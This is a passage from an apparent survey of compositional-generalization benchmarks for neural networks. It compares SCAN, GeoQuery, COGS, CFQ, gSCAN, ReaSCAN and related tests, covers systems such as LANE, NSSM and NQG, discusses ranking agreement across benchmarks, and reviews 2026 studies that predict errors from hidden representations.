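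In 2020, several research groups reported systems with perfect scores on SCAN's compositional splits. *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2020) introduced LANE, which translates a command piece by piece. Given "walk twice", it translates "walk" as WALK, stores the result in a memory and replaces the word with a variable. It then translates the variable followed by "twice" as two copies of whatever the memory holds. What it learns about "twice" therefore applies to any verb.

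LANE scored 100 per cent on the jump, around-right, length and MCD splits. It learned by trial and error, with one reward for correct actions and another for steps that use only variables. Without the second reward, it scored zero on around-right. When Liu, An and colleagues trained it on all the commands from the beginning, instead of starting with the shortest, it scored zero even on the random split.

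*Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a similar system, NSSM, in which a neural network operates a symbolic machine instead of writing the actions itself. The machine can set one phrase aside while it works on another. NSSM scored 100 per cent on the jump, around-right and length splits in all five runs. One part of the network learns to group words that work alike, such as "twice" and "thrice". Without that part, three of the five runs scored about 20 per cent on the length split, roughly what the phrase-book learner would get. A typical mistake was to apply "thrice" too early in "jump around right thrice", which gives 16 actions instead of the correct 24.

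*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that proposes complete sets of rules and checks them against the examples until one set fits. The system also solved SCAN, but only after training on artificial grammars. Chen and colleagues point out that these grammars have much the same format as SCAN's.

NQG, the rule-extracting program that Shaw and colleagues built, needs no such preparation. It starts with one rule for each training example, which is a phrase book of whole commands. It then looks for general rules that would allow it to delete existing ones. Suppose it has these six:

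```
walk → WALK          walk twice → WALK WALK
run  → RUN           run twice  → RUN RUN
look → LOOK          look twice → LOOK LOOK
```

NQG can add the rule "[1] twice → [1] [1]", where [1] is a gap that any phrase can fill, and delete the three rules on the right. Those contain twelve words and actions, while the new rule has one word and three gaps. NQG makes such a change if it lowers the total cost:

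cost = *a* × (number of gaps) + *b* × (number of words and actions) − Σ log₂ *p*

The first two terms measure the size of the rules, weighted by the constants *a* and *b*. In the last term, *p* is the fraction of possible ways to apply the rules to a training command that give the correct answer. If half do, that command adds one bit to the total. The search ends when no new rule lowers the total.

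All of NQG's gaps are of the same kind, so "jump" can go wherever "walk" can. The jump split's training set doesn't establish this, but NQG's design assumes it. Having only one kind of gap also makes some commands ambiguous. For example, "walk and jump twice" could mean repeating both actions or only the jump. NQG scores the possible interpretations with a neural network that includes the pretrained language model BERT, then uses the highest-scoring one.

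### The same systems on GeoQuery

Nobody appears to have tested LANE or NSSM on GeoQuery. Chen and colleagues say they left out natural-language datasets because most of them test how well a model handles ambiguous and noisy language rather than new combinations. This is true of GeoQuery's standard split but not of its compositional splits.

Shaw and colleagues compared several systems on both SCAN and GeoQuery. In the table below, CGPS is a 2019 network that represents primitives separately from the words that modify them. The last row is Shaw and colleagues' combination of NQG and T5.

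| System | SCAN jump | SCAN length | SCAN MCD | GeoQuery standard | GeoQuery template | GeoQuery length | GeoQuery TMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stream network (Russin and colleagues) | 91.0% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 77.5% | 70.6% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| CGPS | 98.8% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 62.1% | 32.8% | 9.3% | 32.3% |
| T5-Base | 99.5% | 14.4% | 15.4% | 92.9% | 87.0% | 39.1% | 54.3% |
| NQG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.8% | 61.9% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
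| NQG with T5-Base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% | 88.8% | 52.2% | 56.6% |

A system's rank on SCAN does not reliably predict its rank on GeoQuery. CGPS did better than T5 on SCAN's length split but far worse on GeoQuery's. The two-stream network scored 91.0 per cent on SCAN's jump split but zero on GeoQuery's TMCD split. The zero is odd because the same network scored 70.6 per cent on GeoQuery's template split and 23.6 per cent on its length split. It may come from a failure in training, so it is weak evidence.

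NQG's accuracy fell from 100 per cent on SCAN's MCD splits to 41.1 per cent on GeoQuery's TMCD split, but about 23 points of that drop also appeared on GeoQuery's standard split. The queries NQG produced were nearly always right on both GeoQuery splits, but it produced queries for only 80.2 per cent of the standard questions and fewer than half of the TMCD questions. NQG can only use a rule if the words of the question match it exactly, so *s* in the formula above accounts for much of the drop. The problem was worse on Spider, where NQG's rules covered less than 2 per cent of the questions in every split.

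Combining NQG with T5-Base provides evidence that some of what solves SCAN is useful elsewhere. Compared with T5-Base alone, the combination raised accuracy by 13 points on GeoQuery's length split, but by only about two points on the template and TMCD splits.

Herzig and Berant (2020) had more success with a single system in *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*. Their parser labels every stretch of words in a question as the name of something in the database, a combination of smaller parts, or words that add nothing to the meaning. It then assembles the query from the labelled parts. Herzig and Berant rewrote SCAN's answers as programs, and the parser scored 100 per cent on two of Loula and colleagues' splits, around-right and "[verb] right". On their own splits of GeoQuery, which they scored by comparing answers, it got 82.2 per cent on template and 63.6 per cent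 on length. The best of the other models got 67.0 and 26.1 per cent.

Part of this success came from a word list, in which Herzig and Berant listed up to two English phrases for each symbol in the query language. Without the list, the parser's scores dropped to 65.9 and 41.4 per cent. The length score was still well above the other models', so the parser's way of combining parts helped on both datasets. In the same experiments, however, BART scored 100 per cent on around-right but had the lowest score of all on GeoQuery's length split, 19.3 per cent.

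### From SCAN to translation

Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, asked whether changes that help a network on SCAN also help it translate. They made a Transformer more like a convolutional network because convolutional networks had done better on the jump split. They first added a gate, a learned number that controls how much attention contributes in each layer, and then combined it with three ways of making the network favour nearby words.

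| Network | SCAN jump | German to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 3.4% | 34.64 |
| With a gate | 17.2% | 34.28 |
| Gate, convolution instead of self-attention | 25.7% | 33.44 |
| Gate, attention with a limited reach | 33.6% | 34.32 |
| Gate, attention that depends on distance | 43.0% | 34.66 |

All four changes helped on the jump split, but none produced a real gain in translation, and three made it slightly worse. (The SCAN scores are the best from a range of settings, which the researchers compared on the test set itself.)

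Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the benefit would appear where training data were scarce or the test required new combinations. So they tested the last network in the table on translation between English and two languages with little training data, Nepali and Sinhala. Its BLEU scores were 3.6 to 13.1 per cent higher than the plain Transformer's. These are relative gains on very low scores, and the largest was a rise from 4.43 to 5.01 points.

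They also built a counterpart to the jump split from English and French parliamentary records. In French, some adjectives come before the noun and others after it. In the training set, "response" appears with only one adjective, "specific", which follows the noun in French. The test set has phrases like "new response", where the French adjective comes first. They did this with eight nouns and counted how many of the 659 test translations contained both the right noun and the right adjective. The modified network scored 14 per cent higher than the plain Transformer, again in relative terms.

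It is plausible that SCAN-style composition helps in such cases, but the evidence comes from one modified network, which the researchers chose because it was the only one that did no worse on German. The network with limited reach also improved greatly on the jump split, from 3.4 to 33.6 per cent, yet it translated worse than the plain Transformer in all four Nepali and Sinhala tests. A better SCAN score therefore did not always come with better translation, even when data were scarce. Chaabouni and colleagues warn against designing networks too closely around SCAN.

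### Counting agreements between rankings

Comparing a few systems on a few splits can only give examples of disagreement. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed a general measure called concurrence, which is the correlation between the same models' scores on two benchmarks. They compared 32 question-answering benchmarks using 20 modelling approaches and found high concurrence among benchmarks written by people, even when their texts and questions were very different.

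Sun and colleagues applied the measure to compositional tests. They trained six approaches on 18 splits of SCAN, GeoQuery, Spider and COGS, including each dataset's ordinary random or standard split. The table shows average accuracy on three of the splits. Neural-BTG, which was designed for compositional tasks, is the model that confused left and right on SCAN.

| Approach | GeoQuery template | GeoQuery length | SCAN length |
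|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 91.0% | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| BART | 77.1% | 36.1% | 0.7% |
| Transformer | 56.7% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 55.9% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| Neural-BTG | 53.5% | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, reading in one direction | 46.5% | 18.5% | 15.3% |

Their correlation is Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores. For every pair of approaches, it asks whether both splits put the same one ahead. Such a pair is concordant, and a pair in opposite orders is discordant. Without ties, the formula is:

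τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Six approaches form 15 pairs, and 13 of these pairs are in the same order on GeoQuery's template and length splits. The other two pairs compare the bidirectional LSTM with Neural-BTG and with the other LSTM. The bidirectional LSTM is ahead of both on the template split but behind both on the length split. Kendall's τ is therefore (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73.

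Sun and colleagues published a value of 0.62 for this pair of splits. Their figures reflect the rankings in individual runs, whereas averaging the scores first hides some of the variation. On the template split, the Transformer, the bidirectional LSTM and Neural-BTG are within about three points of each other, but their scores have standard deviations of four to seven points across runs. Their order can easily change from one run to the next, and one more discordant pair would lower the τ computed from averaged scores to 0.60.

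The model rankings on the GeoQuery and SCAN length splits agree much less. The two LSTMs come first and third on SCAN but are the bottom two on GeoQuery. By average score, seven pairs of models are in the same order on both splits, seven are in the opposite order and one is tied, so Kendall's τ is 0. The published value is −0.09.

Agreement was low overall:

| Pairs of splits | Average concurrence |
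|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.22 |
| Both from datasets that people wrote (GeoQuery, Spider) | 0.54 |
| Both from computer-generated datasets (SCAN, COGS) | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different kinds of split | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same kind of split | 0.32 |
| A split compared with itself in other runs | 0.76 |

The last row is a practical upper limit, because two splits can hardly agree better than one split agrees with itself. Sun and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold for high concurrence to 0.7, from the 0.8 used by Liu, Lee and colleagues, but still only 10 of the 153 pairs reached it. None of the ten combines a SCAN split with a GeoQuery split. SCAN's three MCD splits had values of −0.02, 0.18 and −0.03 with GeoQuery's TMCD split, although all four are based on the same idea. Replacing familiar words with invented ones in the turn-left split also changed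 the ranking, and the new versions had values below 0.3 with the original.

GeoQuery's own splits agree with each other much better. The TMCD split has a concurrence of 0.65 with the template split and 0.63 with the length split, but it also has 0.68 with the standard split, which hardly tests composition. The agreement among the four splits may therefore reflect general skill at turning these questions into FunQL rather than convergent validity. The same doubt applies to Spider, since two of the highest values in the study, 0.84 and 0.83, are between GeoQuery's standard split and Spider's template and TMCD splits. These splits seem to lack discriminant validity, at least for these six approaches.

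### How much the low agreement proves

With only six approaches to rank, a single τ value such as −0.09 or 0.18 is very imprecise, because τ between two unrelated rankings of six would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The averages over many pairs are more reliable, but they all depend on the same six approaches. Sun and colleagues left out systems like NQG, which they considered too narrow for their study. A different selection could have produced more agreement or less.

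Many of the SCAN scores are also too low to rank the approaches. Of the 42 average scores on SCAN's seven compositional splits, 22 are below 2 per cent. On the jump split, T5 scored 95.0 per cent and the other five approaches scored 0.4 per cent or less. T5 also comes first on every GeoQuery split, so the five pairs that include T5 are concordant. If the order of the others on the jump split is random, the remaining ten pairs should cancel out on average, giving an expected τ of 5/15 = 0.33. The published τ values for the jump split and GeoQuery's four splits are between 0.31 and 0.39. These values therefore reflect little more than T5 doing best on both datasets.

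Sun and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by correlating the average accuracy on each pair of splits with the pair's concurrence, and found almost no relationship (*r* = 0.026). This is only partly reassuring, because the correlation measures a straight-line trend. Scores bunch together on both very easy and very hard splits, which lowers agreement at both extremes, and a straight-line measure could miss that pattern.

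Concurrence also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Two splits can rank models differently even if all the models have trouble with new combinations on both. In the study, the six approaches and 14 compositional splits give 84 average scores, and 83 of them are lower than the same approach's score on the random or standard split of that dataset. The exception is T5, which scored a tenth of a point higher on the jump split. The finding that new combinations are harder therefore holds across all four datasets, although the model rankings differ.

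Good tests may still show low agreement if different kinds of split measure separate abilities, such as systematicity and productivity. In that case, splits of the same kind should agree across datasets. The length splits offer the best check, because Sun and colleagues had one for each dataset, including one they made for COGS. The concurrence between GeoQuery and COGS was 0.54, but the average over all six pairs was 0.16, and none of the three pairs that included SCAN was above 0.01. If these splits do measure separate abilities, those abilities must be narrower than "handling longer outputs" and at least partly specific to each dataset.

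## Other tests and what each one repairs

Sun and colleagues found low agreement, which is a good reason not to base a claim about composition on one dataset. Researchers have built many others, usually to correct a particular fault in SCAN or one of its successors. Some tests, such as the reversed dataset NACS, the versions with more verbs and the MCD splits, change one thing about SCAN. Others use new data or measure something besides the score.

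### Larger grammars: COGS and CFQ

SCAN's 13 words form only commands. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger fragment of English, made up of statements. The logical formula for "A dog helped Emma" is:

```
dog(x_1) AND help.agent(x_2, x_1) AND help.theme(x_2, Emma)
```

Here x_1 is a dog, and x_2 is an event in which x_1 helps Emma. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero.

The test has 21 kinds of new combination. Eighteen put a familiar word into a new role, for example by making "Lina" the object of a sentence when the name appeared only as a subject in training. Weißenhorn and colleagues describe this part of the test as learning to fill fixed templates, which is close to what SCAN's jump split requires. The other three kinds require a new sentence structure. In one, training includes sentences like "Emma ate the cake on the table", where "the cake on the table" is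 the object, and the test uses the same phrase as the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest phrases or clauses more deeply than any training sentence.

Kim and Linzen's networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences and 16 to 35 per cent on the new combinations. Later models did much better overall, but the breakdown in *ReCOGS* places nearly all of their success in one part of the test:

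| Model | New roles for words | Longer phrase as subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper phrases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 91% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 79% |
| T5 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 83% |
| Transformer (Csordás and colleagues) | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

A model that handled every new role but no new structure would score 18/21, or 86 per cent. The 81 per cent that Csordás and colleagues reached with better training settings therefore includes no success on new structures.

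Some of that failure comes from the way COGS writes its formulas. It numbers each variable by its word's position in the sentence, and exact match rejects any other number, even though renaming a variable throughout a formula doesn't change the meaning. In "The cake on the table burned", the cake is x_1. In training, a noun with a phrase like "on the table" attached is always an object, so it comes later in the sentence and has a higher number. The network therefore has to combine x_1 with the symbols for an attached phrase, which it never saw in training and which has nothing to do with meaning.

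Even symbols that carry no information affected the scores. COGS writes each variable as three symbols, "x", "_" and a number. *ReCOGS* reports that deleting the first two raised a Transformer's average accuracy over 20 runs from 74 to 92 per cent on names that moved from subject to object. Deletion did little for new structures. Joining training examples into longer ones and rewriting the formulas without changing their meaning helped more there. The revised dataset, also called ReCOGS, drops the redundant symbols and cuts the link between a variable's number and its word's position. It is still very hard for models, and the paper acknowledges that any choice of formula is somewhat arbitrary.

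An earlier revision removed the variables altogether. Scores rose sharply, but the new formulas could not express everything the old ones did. For example, the formula for "A zebra needs to walk" became one in which a zebra needs a zebra to walk, without specifying that both are the same animal.

CFQ is the collection of film questions for which Keysers and colleagues developed MCD splits. Its grammar has 443 rules, compared with SCAN's 38. Its 239,357 questions have 34,921 different query patterns once names and properties are blanked out, compared with GeoQuery's 98. One of the simpler questions asks whether Dianna Rhodes's spouse produced *Soldier Blue*. A program generates each question together with a database query, then runs the query on Freebase, a public database of facts, to find real names that fit. If no names fit, it discards the question.

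On the first MCD split, the most common error was leaving out part of the question. For example, the best network left out "female" when given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?" All three networks made 68 per cent of their errors on the same questions, so the difficulty depended more on the question than on the type of network.

CFQ has a larger grammar than SCAN and a larger collection of questions than GeoQuery, but it lacks the varied wording of GeoQuery's human-written questions. It also largely avoids ambiguity and has no negation or comparatives.

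### Commands in a world: gSCAN and ReaSCAN

In SCAN, "walk left" always gives the same two actions because the commands don't refer to any surroundings. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, by Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, introduced gSCAN (grounded SCAN), which places the commands in a grid of coloured circles, squares and cylinders. For "walk to the small red circle cautiously", the network has to find the right circle and produce the moves that lead to it, looking both ways before each step. The meaning of "small" depends on the grid, since a circle of size 2 can be "the small circle" or "the big circle" depending on the size of the circle it appears with.

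Most of gSCAN's tests share one training set of more than 300,000 demonstrations. The baseline model encodes the command with an LSTM and the grid with a convolutional network.

| What is new in the test | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the arrangement of the grid (random split) | 97.7% |
| Pushing a heavy square, after only pulling it | 92.5% |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.0% |
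| Pulling something "while spinning" | 22.7% |
| Answers longer than 15 actions | 2.1% |
| A target to the south-west | 0.0% |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0.0% |
| "Cautiously", after 50 examples | 4.6% |

The grid makes some of these failures easier to diagnose than SCAN's. With a target to the south-west, the network's attention was on the correct cell, but it usually walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. It finished in the correct row or column 63 per cent of the time. It had apparently identified the target's location but could not combine the two familiar movements.

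The 35 per cent accuracy for "small" is less impressive than it looks. When the command also named a colour, accuracy was 53 per cent, but each grid contained exactly two circles of that colour, so the network was probably choosing between them at random.

Ruis and colleagues also tried GECA, the fragment-swapping method that had done well on SCAN's jump and around-right splits. It helped on only one gSCAN test, in which a red square was the target for the first time, raising accuracy from 24 to 79 per cent. They conclude that methods designed for SCAN largely exploit its peculiarities, but GECA is the only such method they tested. They judged several others inapplicable to gSCAN in their current form, which suggests that those methods were designed too narrowly but doesn't show that they fail on gSCAN.

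gSCAN turned out to have peculiarities of its own. Wu, Kreiss and colleagues, in *ReaSCAN*, point out three limitations:

- Word order hardly matters. "Walk to the red square cautiously" remains clear when scrambled, whereas SCAN's "walk twice and jump thrice" does not.
- Most of the other objects in the grid are irrelevant, because changing their colour or position would leave the answer the same.
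- Many commands contain words that the network can ignore. The test of the new phrase "yellow square" needs both words in only 62.7 per cent of cases. In another 25.2 per cent, the colour alone picks out the target.

ReaSCAN adds relative clauses, as in "push the circle that is in the same row as a blue cylinder". It also adds objects to the grid that the network would pick if it misread the command in a particular way, such as by ignoring a colour or confusing the descriptions of two objects. On commands with two relative clauses, gSCAN's baseline network scored 90 per cent when the extra objects were random and 53 per cent when they were chosen this way.

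A stronger network, which represents objects and their relations as a graph, scored about 97 per cent even with the misleading objects. It did worse on new combinations, scoring 42 per cent when the target was a red square and 22 per cent on commands with one relative clause inside another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their commands, which all follow a fixed pattern, are still far from natural language. Later researchers have looked for unintended shortcuts in ReaSCAN too.

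### Separate abilities, and grammars made at random

A single accuracy figure can reflect several abilities at once. *Compositionality decomposed* tests five abilities separately, using instructions for editing strings of letters. "Repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and instructions can nest. In "append swap F G H , repeat I J", "swap" exchanges the first and last letters to give H G F, "repeat" gives I J I J, and "append" joins the two results to give H G F I J I J.

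The PCFG SET dataset has about 100,000 examples, whose lengths and nesting depths match those of a collection of English sentences. The researchers trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer.

| Test | Method | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Random division of the examples | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | Hold out four pairs of neighbouring functions, such as "swap repeat" | 53% | 56% | 72% |
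| Productivity | Train on up to eight functions, test on nine or more | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Replace a function's name with a synonym seen only in simple instructions | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | Make the network solve the innermost part first and work outwards | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | Add rare exceptions to training and count how often the network applies the rule to them | 68% | 79% | 88% |

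The substitutivity and localism figures measure consistency, meaning the share of cases in which the network produced the same answer both ways, whether or not it was right. The overgeneralisation figure is the highest share reached during training. A higher figure is not always better, because a good learner should eventually accept a real exception.

The networks scored well on the ordinary test without necessarily having learned each function as a separate step. For "reverse echo A B C D E", where "echo" repeats the last letter, a network could often answer the whole instruction correctly but fail to reverse A B C D E E when given that string directly. The researchers suggest that it had learned the pair of functions as a unit. But training never applied a function directly to a string of more than five letters, so the localism test also measures how well a network handles longer strings.

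The substitutivity test has a similar ambiguity. A network's two answers can match because it recognises the synonym or because it has learned both words correctly. When at least one answer was wrong, the Transformer's answers matched only 34 per cent of the time. The researchers warn against general conclusions about the three types of network, because they did not search for the best settings. Csordás and colleagues later improved the Transformer's performance on the productivity test by training it for longer.

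All these datasets come from hand-written grammars, so a result on one may hold only for its grammar. In 2022, Valvoda and colleagues generated artificial languages at random. Each came from a finite-state transducer, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time, moves from one state to another and writes output as it goes. Networks tended to learn a machine's behaviour completely or not at all. Success depended mostly on how often the training examples used each of the machine's moves, with a rough threshold of 400 examples per move. These machines have fixed memory and cannot represent nesting of unlimited depth, so the finding may not apply to languages like PCFG SET.

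### Comparing networks with people

Lake and Baroni assumed that a person would understand "dax twice". In 2019, they and Linzen tested people on a small invented language, and in 2023 Lake and Baroni compared people with a network on the same kind of task. Participants in the 2023 study saw 14 instructions made of invented words, each paired with a row of coloured circles as its answer. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "fep" works like SCAN's "thrice". Another word, "kiki", reversed the order of the phrases on either side of it, as "after" does in SCAN.

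About 80 per cent of people's answers to new instructions followed the rules. Many of the mistakes had a recognisable logic. Some people gave one circle for every word, and some kept the phrases in their spoken order where "kiki" should have reversed them. The networks' errors on SCAN's around-right split rarely have such a logic. Exact match on SCAN assumes that a compositional learner would be nearly perfect, and the human result weakens that assumption.

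The network in the 2023 study was a Transformer trained by meta-learning, that is, on a long series of small languages. The words changed their meanings from one language to the next, so memorising them didn't help and the network had to infer each language from its examples. It was about as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. The similar mistakes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lake and Baroni had put errors of these kinds into the training examples.

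A version trained for SCAN made almost no errors on splits that put a familiar word in a new place, including jump and around-right, but it failed completely on the length split. On COGS, it also succeeded with words in new roles and failed with new structures. This kind of practice seems to teach a network that words are interchangeable, which the jump split's training set doesn't establish.

Critics have focused on how much the practice helps the network. Discussing a 2019 version of the method, Ruis and colleagues had already noted that it was unclear how to design such practice for gSCAN, which has no simple pairing of words with actions to shuffle. In 2025, Woydt and colleagues argued that these networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow form of meta-learning. The 2023 result counters the claim that a standard network cannot behave systematically, but it is not evidence that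 ordinary training produces such behaviour.

### Predicting errors from a network's internal representations

All the tests so far judge a network by its answers. Two studies from 2026 look at the hidden states instead.

The January study, *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tests whether the network's state for "walk twice" can be calculated from its states for "walk" and "twice". A small additional model, called a probe, learns to make this calculation. The homomorphism error is the average squared distance between the probe's prediction and the actual state. It should be low if the network represents "twice" the same way with every verb.

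The researchers trained small Transformers on a simplified language like SCAN, with "twice", "thrice" and "then". In the main experiment, training commands had at most two verbs and test commands had five to twelve. Adding up to 15 meaningless words to the training commands raised the homomorphism error from about 0.002 to 0.012 and lowered accuracy from about 47 to 42 per cent. A curve fitted to the results accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. That is a close fit, but accuracy varied by only about five points, and all of the variation came from adding meaningless words. Changing the number of layers from one to ten barely affected the homomorphism error or the accuracy.

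Penalising the error during training improved accuracy, with a *p*-value of 0.023 over five starting seeds. However, the penalty probably does not reward composition itself. In this version, the probe receives the states for the verb and for "twice", and its target is the average of the two. A probe that had learned to take averages would have no error, no matter how the network represented the phrase.

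The June study, *Adversarial Concept Search*, starts from the idea that a network confuses words whose representations point in similar directions. For a command with *n* different words, it calculates the compositional interference:

CI = maxᵢ (1/*n*) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|

Here *a*ᵢ is the average hidden state for word *i*, and cos is cosine similarity. For example, a command might contain "jump", "left" and "twice". If "jump" and "twice" have a cosine of 0.6 and the other two pairs have 0.1, the largest sum of one word's cosines with the other two is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the interference is 0.7/3 = 0.23. If all three cosines were 0.1, the interference would be 0.2/3 = 0.07.

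The researchers trained Transformers of four sizes on 4 to 80 per cent of SCAN's commands and ranked the test commands by interference. The models were more likely to fail on commands with more interference, but the relationship was weak. The strongest correlation with correct answers was −0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. In 11 of 13 settings, interference predicted errors better than the frequency of the words or their pairings in training did. The researchers also compared 75 networks trained on the same data with different seeds. A network's own interference scores predicted its errors slightly better than other networks' scores did, so the measure reflects something about the individual network as well as its data.

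These were random divisions of SCAN, so the errors are not those that its compositional splits produce. The measure also ignores word order and repetition. "Walk and jump twice" and "jump and walk twice" contain the same words, so they get the same score, although one may be harder for the network.

The researchers found a similar pattern in larger language models. They asked Llama-3.2-3B two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those whose steps it could answer separately. Ranking these questions by interference scored 0.87 for picking out failures, compared with 0.78 for a random ranking. The ranking beat chance only after they sorted the hidden states into groups, partly by visual inspection, and subtracted each group's average.
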